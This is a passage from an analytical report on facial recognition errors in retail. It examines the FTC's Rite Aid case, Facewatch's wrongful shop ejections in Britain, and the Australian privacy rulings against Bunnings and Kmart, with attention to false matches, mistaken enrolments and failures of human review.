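Employees who acted on false matches followed customers around stores, searched them, accused them in front of their children or employers, and called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother complained to the company that she had to miss work because the girl was so upset. Some customers could not buy the medicine they had come for because employees told them to leave.

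In another case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that Rite Aid employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Rite Aid's alerts generally showed the two pictures together, so a glance should have been enough to see the mismatch. The company investigated the incident internally but, according to the FTC, did not change its policies to address the risks to people of different races and genders.

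An earlier case suggests that such failures of human review were not new. According to Moguldom, a customer named Tristan Jackson-Stankunas told Reuters that a manager ordered him to leave a Los Angeles store in September 2016 because of a picture taken at another Rite Aid in 2013. He saw the picture on the manager's phone and said he had nothing in common with the man except that both were Black. The manager eventually let him buy his air freshener. Moguldom presents this as an error of facial recognition, though a manager with an old photograph could have made the same mistake without it.

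Rite Aid's choice of stores for facial recognition put some communities under far more surveillance than others. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest racial or ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Stores in those areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as stores elsewhere. Even if the software had been equally accurate for every group, most of the stores where it could flag someone would have been in those areas.

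Rite Aid said in 2020 that it had chosen stores for facial recognition based on local and national crime statistics and each store's theft history and infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech*. The FTC alleges that the company prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes. Both accounts could be true, but the FTC objects that Rite Aid never considered whether its criteria would affect minority communities more than others.

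The evidence that the software itself made more mistakes with some groups is weaker. The FTC says in its press release that the technology was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. The complaint supports this indirectly. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. The inference is reasonable, but the FTC gives no error rates, and the race of a neighbourhood's largest group is only a rough guide to the race of a store's shoppers.

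The comparison between men and women has a similar weakness. The FTC found that low scores were more common in alerts for enrolments with typically feminine names, but most enrolments had no name by July 2020, so the comparison leaves out much of the watchlist. An employee of a store in a Black neighbourhood of Detroit told Reuters that the first vendor's system "doesn’t pick up Black people well", according to Gizmodo Australia. This is one person's impression of software that Rite Aid later replaced. Rite Aid could have settled the question with a test, but the FTC alleges that it never tried to.

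Several customers told Rite Aid they believed employees had stopped them because of their race. One wrote that employees should be "absolutely sure" before approaching someone in this way, and that "every black man is not [a] thief".

### What Rite Aid knew, and what it could have found out

If the FTC's account is accurate, Rite Aid knew that the software produced many false matches and that a single bad picture could cause dozens of them. It also knew that many of its pictures did not meet its own rules and that employees often ignored its procedures. It had received complaints from customers who said they were humiliated after false matches.

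The executive who complained about dozens of false alerts, the people who read customers' letters and the employees in Los Angeles who kept getting alerts about a stranger from the Bronx may never have shared what they knew. The FTC does not allege that any one person knew about all of these problems. That is a poor defence, because Rite Aid had put nobody in a position to gather the reports together.

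Rite Aid could have found the worst enrolments in its own records, using only the identity of each enrolment, the store that made it, and the time and place of each alert. Sorting enrolments by number of alerts would have exposed the Bronx picture, and searching for enrolments with alerts on both coasts within a few hours would have exposed many others. The outcomes that employees did record would have confirmed the problem, since over 100 of them were bad matches to the Norfolk enrolment alone. Comparing instructions with recorded actions would have shown that employees were expelling people they had been told to watch.

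The vendor held some of this data, so Rite Aid might have had to ask for it. The analysis required no new technology or better software, and the FTC later did it from outside the company.

Rite Aid also could not have learned from its records how many false matches the first vendor's system produced, because nobody tracked outcomes during the years it was in use. Nearly all of the FTC's figures come from the programme's last eight months. The "thousands" of recorded false matches are therefore a minimum for that short period, and the number for the whole programme could be far higher.

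Rite Aid could not identify mistaken enrolments from its records either, because later alerts for those people would have looked correct. The FTC's evidence is almost entirely about false matches and includes no estimate of how many people on the watchlist had done nothing wrong. The company also could not know how many innocent customers had left and never complained. In July 2020, a Rite Aid executive could not have found out how many innocent people the company had accused.

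The benefits are just as uncertain. Rite Aid said it had installed the system to deter thieves and protect its staff from violence. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Customers could hardly avoid a system that the company kept secret. But the FTC asserts that the harm outweighed the benefits without estimating how many thefts or assaults the system prevented. Because the case was settled, the FTC never had to prove that claim in court.

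### A ban on a company with no stores

The court approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years, until early 2029. It also sets conditions for any later use, including testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. The settlement also covered a separate charge that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security.

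Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos from its facial recognition system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and had to confirm the deletion under oath. It also had to tell other companies that had received the material to delete it. It did not have to tell government bodies to do so, so the police could keep any pictures they had received.

The requirement to delete models goes further than an ordinary privacy remedy, since a vendor that had improved its software with Rite Aid's pictures could lose the improvement as well as the pictures. Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, places this requirement in a line of FTC orders based on the idea that a business should not keep profiting from models built with illegally obtained data. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*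 describes the case as the first time the FTC had used its general power over unfair practices against alleged algorithmic bias.

Deleting the pictures protects the people in them, but it probably also removes the material that an independent researcher would need to recount the false matches or check the FTC's examples.

Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, having filed in October 2023. It emerged as a private company in September 2024 and filed again in May 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* that the last 89 stores closed around the start of October 2025. The remaining company came out of bankruptcy on 31 December after selling substantially all its assets, according to its lawyers, Paul, Weiss (2026).

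Rite Aid closed its last shop less than two years into the five-year ban, before it was allowed to use facial recognition again. Using it under the order's conditions would have shown whether a retailer with Rite Aid's history could run such a system safely.

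## Why do British shops accuse the wrong people when the software is said to be right?

Rite Aid's customers suffered mainly from false matches. British shops that use Facewatch have also thrown out innocent people, but in most of the documented cases the software seems to have matched the face correctly. Sometimes a shop had put the person on the watchlist for a theft that never happened, and sometimes a manager received an alert about one customer and confronted another. Facewatch and its clients call these mistakes "human error", which may well be accurate but doesn't explain why staff in different shops keep making them.

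### How an innocent person gets onto the list

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) says that putting someone on Facewatch's watchlist begins with an employee's suspicion, which doesn't have to meet a criminal threshold. It also says Facewatch receives no information from the police. A shopper may therefore learn of the accusation only when an employee orders them out.

Before a suspect is added to the watchlist, the report goes through two checks. *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that the employee who submits the report must confirm it is accurate, and Facewatch's moderators then review the camera footage and witness accounts. Both checks can fail for the same reason, because a clip of a man leaving with a bag of cat treats may look like theft to anyone who has not seen him at the till, and a second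 person watching the same clip has no more information than the first.

A dishonest report would be even harder to catch. A former security guard told the Guardian that shops had enrolled innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026), a note on the newspaper's investigation of 3 May. This is one person's allegation, but if it is true, the moderators were relying on evidence chosen by someone who wanted the enrolment to go through.

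More than 125 retailers now use the service, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). It sent over 50,000 alerts in March 2026, as Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* reports.

### What the ICO found, and what Facewatch said it had found

The ICO concluded in February 2022 that Facewatch was breaking data protection law. Its closing letter of March 2023 lists breaches concerning fairness and transparency, the purposes for which Facewatch used people's data, how long it kept the data, and its legal grounds for handling biometric and criminal-offence information. The letter also cites the rights of children. The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest, but found that Facewatch had failed to balance it against the rights of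 the people it scanned.

The list does not include Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The ICO blacked out much of the letter and may have raised accuracy there. But the breaches it named concern whether and how Facewatch may hold a suspect's data, not whether the suspect stole anything.

Facewatch then appointed a data protection officer and agreed to keep vulnerable people off the watchlist and to collect less data by concentrating on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences, according to Bonner. Biometric Update reports that an ICO official told the New York Times the changes also included more signs and fewer alerts. The ICO decided that these improvements, some still under way, made further action unnecessary. It had visited sites and interviewed staff, but it based the decision on information that Facewatch provided.

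At least two later enrolments are hard to reconcile with the promise to focus on serious or repeat offenders. In 2025, one woman complained to the ICO that Facewatch had listed her over painkillers worth 39 pence, which she denies stealing, and another was listed over toilet roll, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch comes under the public eye again*. The shops may also have suspected the women of other thefts, but the published accusations are minor.

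Big Brother Watch filed a complaint against Facewatch and the Southern Co-op supermarkets in July 2022. The group said the ICO's findings vindicated it, but the ICO had reached them five months before the complaint. Its objection to the outcome was stronger, since the regulator had identified a long list of breaches and imposed no penalty. Big Brother Watch pointed out that Spain's regulator had fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million for using live facial recognition.

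Facewatch announced on its website that the "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch" and that the regulator had found it "fully compliant". It put the first claim on a banner at a trade event, above the ICO's logo. On 22 May 2023 the ICO said publicly that it had given no blanket approval, and asked Facewatch to revise its statement and remove the logo. The ICO added a similar warning to its own account of the case that day.

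Biometric Update's *Facewatch facial recognition declared compliant with UK data protection law* had already spread the misunderstanding by giving its readers, many of them in the industry, much the same account as Facewatch. The ICO had closed a case about past breaches and warned that it would look again if anyone reported further incidents, but a retailer that relied on such reports could easily have believed that the regulator had tested the system and passed it.

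### Eight shoppers

The best-documented cases since then involve three chains. The table groups the cases by their most likely error, based on the companies' statements where there is no better evidence.

| Shopper | Shop and date | Likely error | How it came to light | What the shopper was offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sara", 19 | Home Bargains, Manchester, February 2024 | False match | Facewatch reportedly admitted mistaken identity | Not reported |
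| Danielle Horan | Two Home Bargains shops in Manchester, reported June 2025 | Mistaken enrolment | Facewatch confirmed that she had paid | Not reported |
| Byron Long, 66 | B&M, Cardiff, 29 April 2025 | Mistaken enrolment | Camera footage showed him paying | Apology and £25 voucher, which he refused |
| Ian Clayton, 67 | Home Bargains, Chester, reported February 2026 | Mistaken enrolment | Facewatch reviewed his record after he contacted it | Deletion of his record |
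| Warren Rajah, 42 | Sainsbury's, Elephant and Castle, February 2026 | Approach to the wrong person | Facewatch found no record of him | Apology and £75 voucher |
| Matt Arnold, 46 | Sainsbury's, East Dulwich, 6 August 2026 | Approach to the wrong person | Sainsbury's contacted him the next day | Apology and £150 voucher, which he gave to a food bank |
| Oleh Sinkevych, 44 | Sainsbury's, Canada Water, 24 October 2026 | Approach to the wrong person | Not reported | Apology and £150 voucher, which he refused |
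| Monia Indge, 58 | Sainsbury's, Bromley, 7 November 2026 | Approach to the wrong person | Sainsbury's admitted the error after she spent days asking | Apology and £150 voucher |

On 9 April 2025, Long bought cat treats for £7. When he came back on 29 April, an employee told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The employee said Facewatch had pictures of him stealing £75 worth of goods on the earlier visit. The footage showed him at the till in a Red Bull Formula 1 jacket, according to *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). Biometric Update suggests the gap between £7 and £75 may point to a mix-up with another transaction.

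Long was also lucky with his timing. B&M staff told him that the shop was due to delete the footage three days after the confrontation. If he had gone in a week later, the proof that he had paid would have been gone, while the accusation would probably still have been on the watchlist.

Two Home Bargains shops escorted Horan out over a report that she had stolen toilet roll. She says neither told her why, so she had nothing specific to dispute between the first ejection and the second. Clayton got an explanation only by asking Facewatch, which sent him a photograph and an allegation that he had hidden goods in a bag. Facewatch later told him he should never have been on the system. Home Bargains declined to comment on his case, and in late February he was still seeking an apology from the chain.

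Facial recognition probably identified Clayton correctly as the man in the shop's report, but the report was wrong. News stories often say that the software "wrongly identified" people like him.

The four Sainsbury's cases follow a different pattern. In *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, Rajah told Paul that he was walking round with a basket when two managers and a guard surrounded him in the aisle. The system had flagged another shopper. Arnold was at a self-service checkout, waiting for someone to approve his alcohol purchase, when two managers refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week". He objected that shoplifters do not scan a trolley full of shopping and a loyalty card. His objection should have made the managers hesitate, but it could not prove they had the wrong person, because someone the shop has listed for theft or aggression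 may well pay on the next visit.

Staff at Canada Water refused to tell Sinkevych what he had supposedly done. In Bromley, several guards escorted Indge out, and staff told her she was banned for life. Indge, who has terminal cancer, told the Guardian, "I am not a glitch, I am a human being." Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise.

The case of "Sara" (a pseudonym) is the most likely to have been a false match by the software. *Innocent woman left horrified after being branded a shoplifter* (Bunn, 2024) reports that after the software flagged her, staff searched her bag, walked her out and told her that every shop using the technology had banned her. Facewatch admitted mistaken identity, according to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2024). "Mistaken identity" could also describe an employee's mistake, but none of the accounts mentions one. She began legal action against Facewatch and the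 retailer, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch*.

Other cases can't be traced to just one of the three errors. TechRadar reports that staff at a Budgens shop told one woman she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The software might have confused her with the thief, a guard might have made the same mistake in the aisle, or someone might have attached the wrong picture to the report.

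The evidence that staff approached the wrong person after a correct alert comes almost entirely from Sainsbury's and Facewatch. Outsiders have not seen the alerts, so they cannot check whether the picture showed the shopper or someone else. Facewatch has an interest in clearing its software. Sainsbury's is more believable because it blames its own staff, but it is also installing the system in many more shops and wants the public to trust it. On balance their account is plausible, particularly in Rajah's case, because Facewatch says it searched for him and found neither an enrolment nor an alert.

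### "Human error, not the technology"

Sainsbury's attributed Arnold's case to human error, "not the facial recognition technology". Facewatch said that it had sent a correct alert and that the retailer had mishandled it, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Both statements can be true, and a better algorithm would not stop a manager from looking at a picture of one man and walking up to another.

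But the system Sainsbury's installed includes both the software, which sends a picture to a phone, and the employee who decides whom to confront. In the same statement about Arnold, Sainsbury's reassured customers that "every match is reviewed by a trained manager". Since the company counts the manager's review as a safeguard, it should also count the manager's mistakes as failures of the system.

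The alerts also make this mistake more likely, because the employee has to find a moving person by eye, using a picture on a phone. Without the alert, nobody at Elephant and Castle would have been looking for a suspect, and Rajah would have finished his shopping. But Facewatch at first told him that it "did not play any part" in what happened, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*.

When the software is very accurate, staff can become the main source of error. On the most favourable reading of Facewatch's accuracy figure, about ten of the 50,000 alerts it sends in a month are false matches. If staff approach someone after half of the alerts and pick the wrong person one time in 500, they confront 50 innocent people. The one-in-500 rate is invented because neither company has published the real one, but even a small rate of human error would cause more mistakes than the software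 does.

The phrase leaves out even more when the error is a mistaken enrolment. After Long complained, Facewatch's head of incident review, Michele Bond, replied that authorised users submit the reports and must confirm their accuracy, and that Facewatch had suspended the user responsible. In the quoted reply, she does not mention Facewatch's own review of reports, which should have been a second check. In the cases of Long, Horan and Clayton, that review either did not happen or failed to catch a false report, and suspending the employee who submitted a report does not fix the review.

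The government made a similar mistake. When GB News asked about Clayton, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that nobody should be wrongly accused "due to errors in facial recognition systems". If the software correctly matched Clayton to an image of himself already in the system, a rule against facial recognition errors would not have protected him.

Calling an incident human error also suggests that retraining is the remedy. In February, Sainsbury's promised extra training for managers at Elephant and Castle. It then made the same kind of mistake at East Dulwich in August, Canada Water in October and Bromley in November. Training may have helped at Elephant and Castle, but staff in the other three shops may have learned nothing from the February mistake.

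Sainsbury's has something close to a stop rule. When a customer complains, it asks Facewatch to suspend alerts to that shop while it investigates, as it did at East Dulwich. Rite Aid had no such safeguard. But the suspension comes only after a complaint and covers only the shop where the incident happened, even when the cause may affect every shop.

Facewatch has since shifted its position. After the Canada Water and Bromley cases it again said that the system had "correctly flagged the individuals it was looking for", but this time it also called the human check "an important safeguard in the process" and said "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time". That is a fairer description than its first reply to Rajah, and it means Facewatch ought to measure how often the human check fails.

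### From the shop to the vendor and back

Rajah asked the staff at Elephant and Castle why they were throwing him out. They pointed to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch, a facial recognition company he had never heard of. He had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a picture of his passport to learn that it had no record of him. Facewatch then sent him back to Sainsbury's, which apologised.

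Indge went through a similar process. Staff told her to scan a QR code on a poster, which took her to Facewatch's website, and she spent several days seeking answers from both companies. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Paul that such back-and-forth is not uncommon. Other shoppers told the Guardian that Facewatch's complaints process was opaque, and one described it as "guilty until proven innocent", according to Retail Systems.

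Shoppers get passed between the shop and the vendor because the two companies divide the work. If staff approach the wrong person, the vendor usually has no record of that shopper, and only the shop can explain what happened. If the shop has enrolled an innocent person, the vendor can see and delete the enrolment, but the proof of payment may be in the shop's footage or till records. Clayton, for example, got his picture from Facewatch but had to ask Home Bargains and the police for the footage. Shoppers often can't tell which error occurred because staff refuse to explain, so a poster that directs everyone to the vendor will send some to the wrong place.

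Delay can also destroy evidence. B&M was about to delete Long's footage when he returned to the shop, and Facewatch keeps alerts for only seven days. A shopper who spends a fortnight finding the right department may find that the original alert has been deleted.

Arnold's case went faster. Staff sent him to Facewatch too, but Sainsbury's head office contacted him the next day, as Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports. A large retailer can evidently resolve such a case within a day when it takes charge.

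### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

By June 2025, more than 35 people had told Big Brother Watch that facial recognition had wrongly flagged them, according to the group's *BBC* (2025), a note on the broadcaster's report about Horan. In the year to May 2026, the group was in contact with 21 such people. So the eight shoppers in the table are not the only ones. These figures do not show whether wrong accusations are becoming more or less common, because the number of people who contact a campaign group depends heavily on whether they have heard of it.

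The true number could be far higher. If one in ten wrongly accused shoppers contacted the group, 21 contacts would imply 210 wrong accusations in a year, or about 0.04% of the roughly 517,000 alerts Facewatch sent in 2025. If one in a hundred did, the total would be 2,100, or about 0.4% of alerts. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and alerts are a poor denominator because staff do not confront someone after every one.

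Complaints can also overstate the problem. Some people who deny stealing did steal, and a campaign group cannot always check their accounts. The woman accused over the 39p painkillers may be innocent, but her case is disputed, whereas the companies accepted that Long and Horan had paid.

In February, Sainsbury's said that Facewatch had never falsely identified anyone in its shops and that Rajah was the first person a manager had wrongly approached. At best, he was the first one Sainsbury's knew about.

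The regulator does not seem to have a national count either. When asked whether it was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras, the ICO said it held no such information (ICO, *IC-471489-C4N9*, 2026). In April, it gave the same answer to a request for internal reports on how it handles complaints about the technology (ICO, *IC-493222-R0G4*, 2026). The ICO may still log individual complaints, but that log would have the same gaps as Big Brother Watch's.

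### What retailers say they gain

Shops have serious reasons to want facial recognition. Police in England and Wales recorded more than 516,000 shoplifting offences in 2024, 20% more than the year before, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft*, though the statisticians who publish the figures caution that police records are not a good guide to trends in crime. The British Retail Consortium estimates that shop staff also face about 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day. If a man threatened a cashier last month, an alert when he walks in gives her time to call a colleague or step away from the till.

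Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its trials, and that 92% of identified offenders did not return. Even half that reduction would be worth having. But Sainsbury's has not published a comparison with similar shops that had no cameras, and if a chain tries the system where theft is worst, theft there may fall somewhat anyway. The 92% may include people who now steal elsewhere. If Sainsbury's relied on Facewatch to spot returning offenders, it would also include those who came back unnoticed.

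Donaldson reports that Facewatch credits its system with stopping about 1,400 incidents of theft, abuse or violence on average, but doesn't say over what period. Facewatch's network averaged about 1,415 alerts a day in 2025, so the company may be counting every alert as a prevented crime. If so, an alert that led staff to throw out an innocent shopper would be counted as one too.

Savings are also hard to judge. According to Biometric Update, one customer told the New York Times that Facewatch had saved an operator of 23 shops £50,000 since 2020. That is about £2,200 a shop over several years, a useful but modest amount.

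The public broadly accepts the retailers' case. In a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults commissioned by Facewatch, 69.5% supported using facial recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect shop workers, and 67% supported systems that keep only the images of "known offenders". A system that met that condition would not have held pictures of Long and Horan.

### An investigation and an expansion

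The ICO has opened an investigation into Long's case. Shipton reports that by 13 February 2026, almost ten months after B&M threw Long out, the ICO had confirmed to him that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. In its 2023 letter, the ICO had warned Facewatch that it might take enforcement action if it learned of further incidents.

Long's case raises the question of accuracy, which was not among the breaches listed in 2023. A B&M employee submitted a false report, and Facewatch, which calls itself the data controller, added it to a database that other shops could use. Each company can argue that the other was partly responsible. A ruling on who had to check the report, and how thoroughly, would matter to every Facewatch client.

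Sainsbury's has meanwhile expanded its use of facial recognition quickly, from two shops in September 2025 to seven by the time its managers ejected Rajah. By July 2026 it had more than 55, with a plan for up to 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The expansion continued after the East Dulwich incident, and at the end of November Tech Times UK described the rollout to 200 shops as under way. If the rate of mistakes per shop stays the same, 200 shops will wrongly accuse nearly four times as many people as 55 did.

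## What did the Australian investigations ask about errors and human checks?

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has ruled against two retailers owned by the conglomerate Wesfarmers over facial recognition: the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount department store Kmart. Both cases were mainly about whether the shop could lawfully scan every visitor's face without consent. Neither ruling established how often the software was wrong or how many innocent people staff stopped. Some evidence about false matches emerged later, when Bunnings challenged the ruling against it and the regulator's barrister cross-examined the company's witnesses.

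### When a shop may scan faces without consent

Under the Privacy Act, biometric data used to identify people is "sensitive information". The Act's Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) require an organisation to have consent to collect it unless an exception applies. The exception that mattered most in both cases applies only if the retailer has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action.

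A shop with thieves easily meets the first condition, so nearly all the argument is about the second. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, decided both cases. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025), she explains that "necessary" means more than helpful or convenient but less than indispensable. The retailer's belief must be sincere and have reasonable grounds. To judge those grounds, she considered how well the system suited its purpose, whether the retailer had less intrusive alternatives, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy.

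Errors are relevant to this test because a system that mostly flags the wrong people is badly suited to catching thieves and harms the people it flags. But the test depends on what the retailer could reasonably believe, and Kind accepted Kmart's argument that someone can reasonably believe a system is necessary without proof that it is. A retailer might therefore pass without counting its false matches.

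### Why Bunnings won the main point

Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 or 63 stores (official accounts differ) in Victoria and New South Wales from November 2018 to November 2021. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* reports that the watchlist held a few hundred people, whom Bunnings had enrolled for actual or suspected violent or criminal conduct. Their pictures came from Bunnings' own cameras and from state police. If a visitor matched nobody on the list, the system deleted the visitor's data in about four milliseconds.

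OAIC's *Bunnings determination* summarises Kind's October 2024 finding that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, probably from hundreds of thousands of people. She also found that it had not properly told customers, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it lacked the procedures to comply with the law. Bunnings' preparations had consisted of legal advice, a presentation to management and training for six staff, according to Dowdle's *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*.

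Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the matter afresh and overturned the finding on consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision* dates the decision to 4 February 2026, although the OAIC's later announcement dates it to March. *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the law firm KWM, explains that Bunnings did not have to prove that facial recognition was objectively necessary, only that its belief was reasonably open to it.

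The tribunal found that it was, mainly because of the violence and theft in the stores. One store manager described threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The tribunal also considered Bunnings different from most retailers because its stores are very large, have several entrances and sell axes and screwdrivers that a violent visitor could pick up.

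Bunnings lost on the other points. Its early signs mentioned only "video surveillance", and later ones said this "may include facial recognition". Bunnings argued that describing the technology in its privacy policy would alert offenders, but the tribunal thought advance notice could deter them. According to the OAIC's report on the day of the decision, the tribunal also held that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment that considered privacy. Rite Aid had also expanded its system without properly assessing the risks to customers.

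### Sixteen false alerts and no correct ones

At Bunnings, alerts went to a small group of trained loss-prevention employees, who checked each match manually. If they confirmed it, they could send a covert security guard, call the police or telephone the store's managers, according to a flow chart Bunnings published. This was better than Rite Aid's arrangement because the person comparing the pictures was trained and did not have to confront anyone. But a guard sent into the aisles still had to find the right customer, and staff seem to have made their mistakes at that step in the Sainsbury's cases.

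Bunnings relied heavily on this manual check at the tribunal hearing in October 2025. Its former security chief, Alex MacDonald, testified that he reviewed false positives "on a daily basis". *Human touch dealt with FRT 'false positives,' Bunnings tells Australian privacy trial* (Panichi, 2025) reports that MacDonald was not worried about misidentification because staff double-checked every alert before anyone approached a customer.

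Panichi (2026), who attended the hearing, reports in *Lowest prices were just the beginning* that the regulator's barrister, Michael Borsky, put it to a witness that Bunnings had recorded sixteen false positives and no correct matches in one two-month period. The regulator's side also suggested that women and people from racial minorities had set off most of the false alerts. Bunnings' head of security operations conceded that the system had made such mistakes, but said that employees used their judgement when checking alerts.

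If half of all alerts were normally correct, the chance of sixteen wrong ones in a row would be about 1 in 65,000. This assumes that the alerts were independent, but one bad picture could have caused several of them. Borsky also had a strong incentive to pick the worst two months. The sixteen errors are therefore good evidence that alert precision was sometimes very low, but weak evidence about the three years as a whole.

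The total number of false alerts is just as uncertain. If the sixteen covered every store, each store had about one false alert every eight months, or roughly 300 across the chain over three years. If MacDonald saw at least one a day, the total would be over 1,000, but he may only have meant that he checked alerts every day. Either total would be low for a chain of this size. Precision could still have been poor, because a few hundred enrolled people spread across two states may rarely have walked into a store with cameras.

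According to KWM, the tribunal took the "significant number of matches and alerts" as evidence that the system worked well. A high count is weak evidence unless someone knows how many of the alerts were correct. In the two months Borsky described, the system produced sixteen alerts and apparently identified nobody. The tribunal also relied on case studies of the system in use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*. Those could show the system sometimes helped, but not how often it was wrong.

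According to InDaily, the tribunal found that staff had manually reviewed the false positives and discarded them. But staff can discard only the false matches they recognise. Suppose the software sends 100 false alerts, and the reviewers reject 90 and wrongly confirm ten. The company would record 90 discarded false positives and count the other ten as correct matches. A security chief relying on those records could honestly testify that the manual check had caught every error. To find the ten it missed, the company would have to identify the people its guards approached, or test its reviewers with pictures for which it already knew the correct answer.

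Bunnings had one safeguard that Rite Aid lacked. Its head of security operations said that after a false positive, Bunnings removed the image that had caused it from the database. At Rite Aid, this strict stop rule would have removed the Bronx picture after the first "Bad Match", instead of leaving it to generate more than 1,000 alerts. However, Bunnings could lose its only picture of a violent man because another customer looked like him. The rule also doesn't address mistaken enrolments.

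The evidence of benefit was also contradictory. Bunnings (2024) had said the trial stores saw a "clear reduction of incidents" compared with stores without the system. According to Panichi, a Bunnings witness said at the hearing that the trial had produced no visible decline in incidents.

### Kmart's search for refund fraud

Kmart had a narrower aim than Bunnings. It wanted to catch people who took goods off the shelf and asked for a refund as if they had bought them. It installed facial recognition in one store in June 2020 and in 27 more between July and December 2021. It switched the system off on 15 July 2022, four days after the OAIC opened an investigation.

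Cameras took five or six pictures of each person who entered, and the system saved the results in a database for that store. If the person later went to the returns counter, the system took more pictures and searched the database for the same face. Staff could then bring up the video of the customer arriving, which they did if the customer had no receipt or something else seemed suspicious. The OAIC redacted what staff looked for in the video, but presumably they were checking whether the customer had carried the item into the store.

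The system also compared people at the counter with a watchlist shared by all 28 stores. Being on this list was one of the suspicious circumstances that led staff to check the video, so an innocent person on it would face extra scrutiny at every later refund.

Kmart's method allowed a kind of error that could not happen at Bunnings. Suppose a woman returns a kettle, and the software matches her to a picture of another customer arriving empty-handed. Her honest refund request now looks like fraud, although she isn't on any watchlist. Staff could see the matched pictures and might notice the mistake, but even a correct match could mislead them if she had carried the kettle in a bag or a pram.

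Kind recognised this uncertainty. She wrote that when staff refused a refund, they were probably forming a suspicion of fraud rather than "detecting" it, as Kmart claimed. This also affects Kmart's measure of success. When staff refused a refund to someone on the watchlist, they recorded the amount and marked the refund as "prevented", so refusing an honest customer could count as a success.

Kind found that the system prevented few frauds, even with any such mistakes included, and that the value of those frauds was minimal compared with Kmart's annual revenue of A$9.2 billion. The OAIC redacted the exact figures. Kmart had described five known techniques of refund fraud without proof of purchase, and the system was suited to addressing only some of them. Kmart's own staff guides listed further limitations. Kind concluded that the system was at best "partially suitable", and she saw no evidence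 that Kmart had considered these limits when it decided the system was necessary.

Kmart had planned to review the system after 12 months of continuous use. It said that lockdowns and masks had interfered with this plan, and that the review also depended on stores using the system and reporting the fraud they prevented. By its own account, stores did not use the system in a way that allowed a proper assessment until the last three or four months. For most of the pilot, Kmart was not collecting the information it needed to judge whether the system worked.

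Kmart also argued that facial recognition was its "only practical means" of managing refund fraud. Kind replied that it could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, used more electronic tags or asked for proof of purchase. Kmart has required proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns since August 2024, and a senior manager testified that this has made customers significantly more aggressive. Kind acknowledged the effect on staff, which could be serious, but pointed out that refusing a refund can provoke a customer whatever method staff use.

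### How Kmart supervised its watchlist

Kmart could not tell the OAIC how many people it had enrolled over the two years. It blamed the "dynamic nature of enrolments", which probably means that it added and deleted people without keeping a running total. It supplied the number enrolled on the final day, but the OAIC redacted that figure. Without the total, nobody could calculate what share of enrolments had been mistaken, even if Kmart had recorded every correction.

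A store employee could enrol a customer straight after watching the video. Members of Kmart's loss-prevention team, whom Kmart called "business partners", could also enrol people at any time. The same team trained store staff, confirmed that they had completed the training, and monitored whether Kmart followed Wesfarmers' minimum standards for facial recognition. Kind described this arrangement without criticising it. But if a member of the team enrolled an innocent person, the team responsible for compliance was also the team that had made the mistake. The published decision mentions no independent person who approved enrolments or checked a sample of them.

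Kmart's compliance checklists did expose some problems. In September 2021, Kmart recorded that its test stores had no notices about facial recognition and that it had no documented process for complaints or for customers' requests to review an identification. It revised the wording of its signs in October. The missing complaints process remained on the list until about March 2022, 21 months after the first store began scanning faces and four months before the system was switched off.

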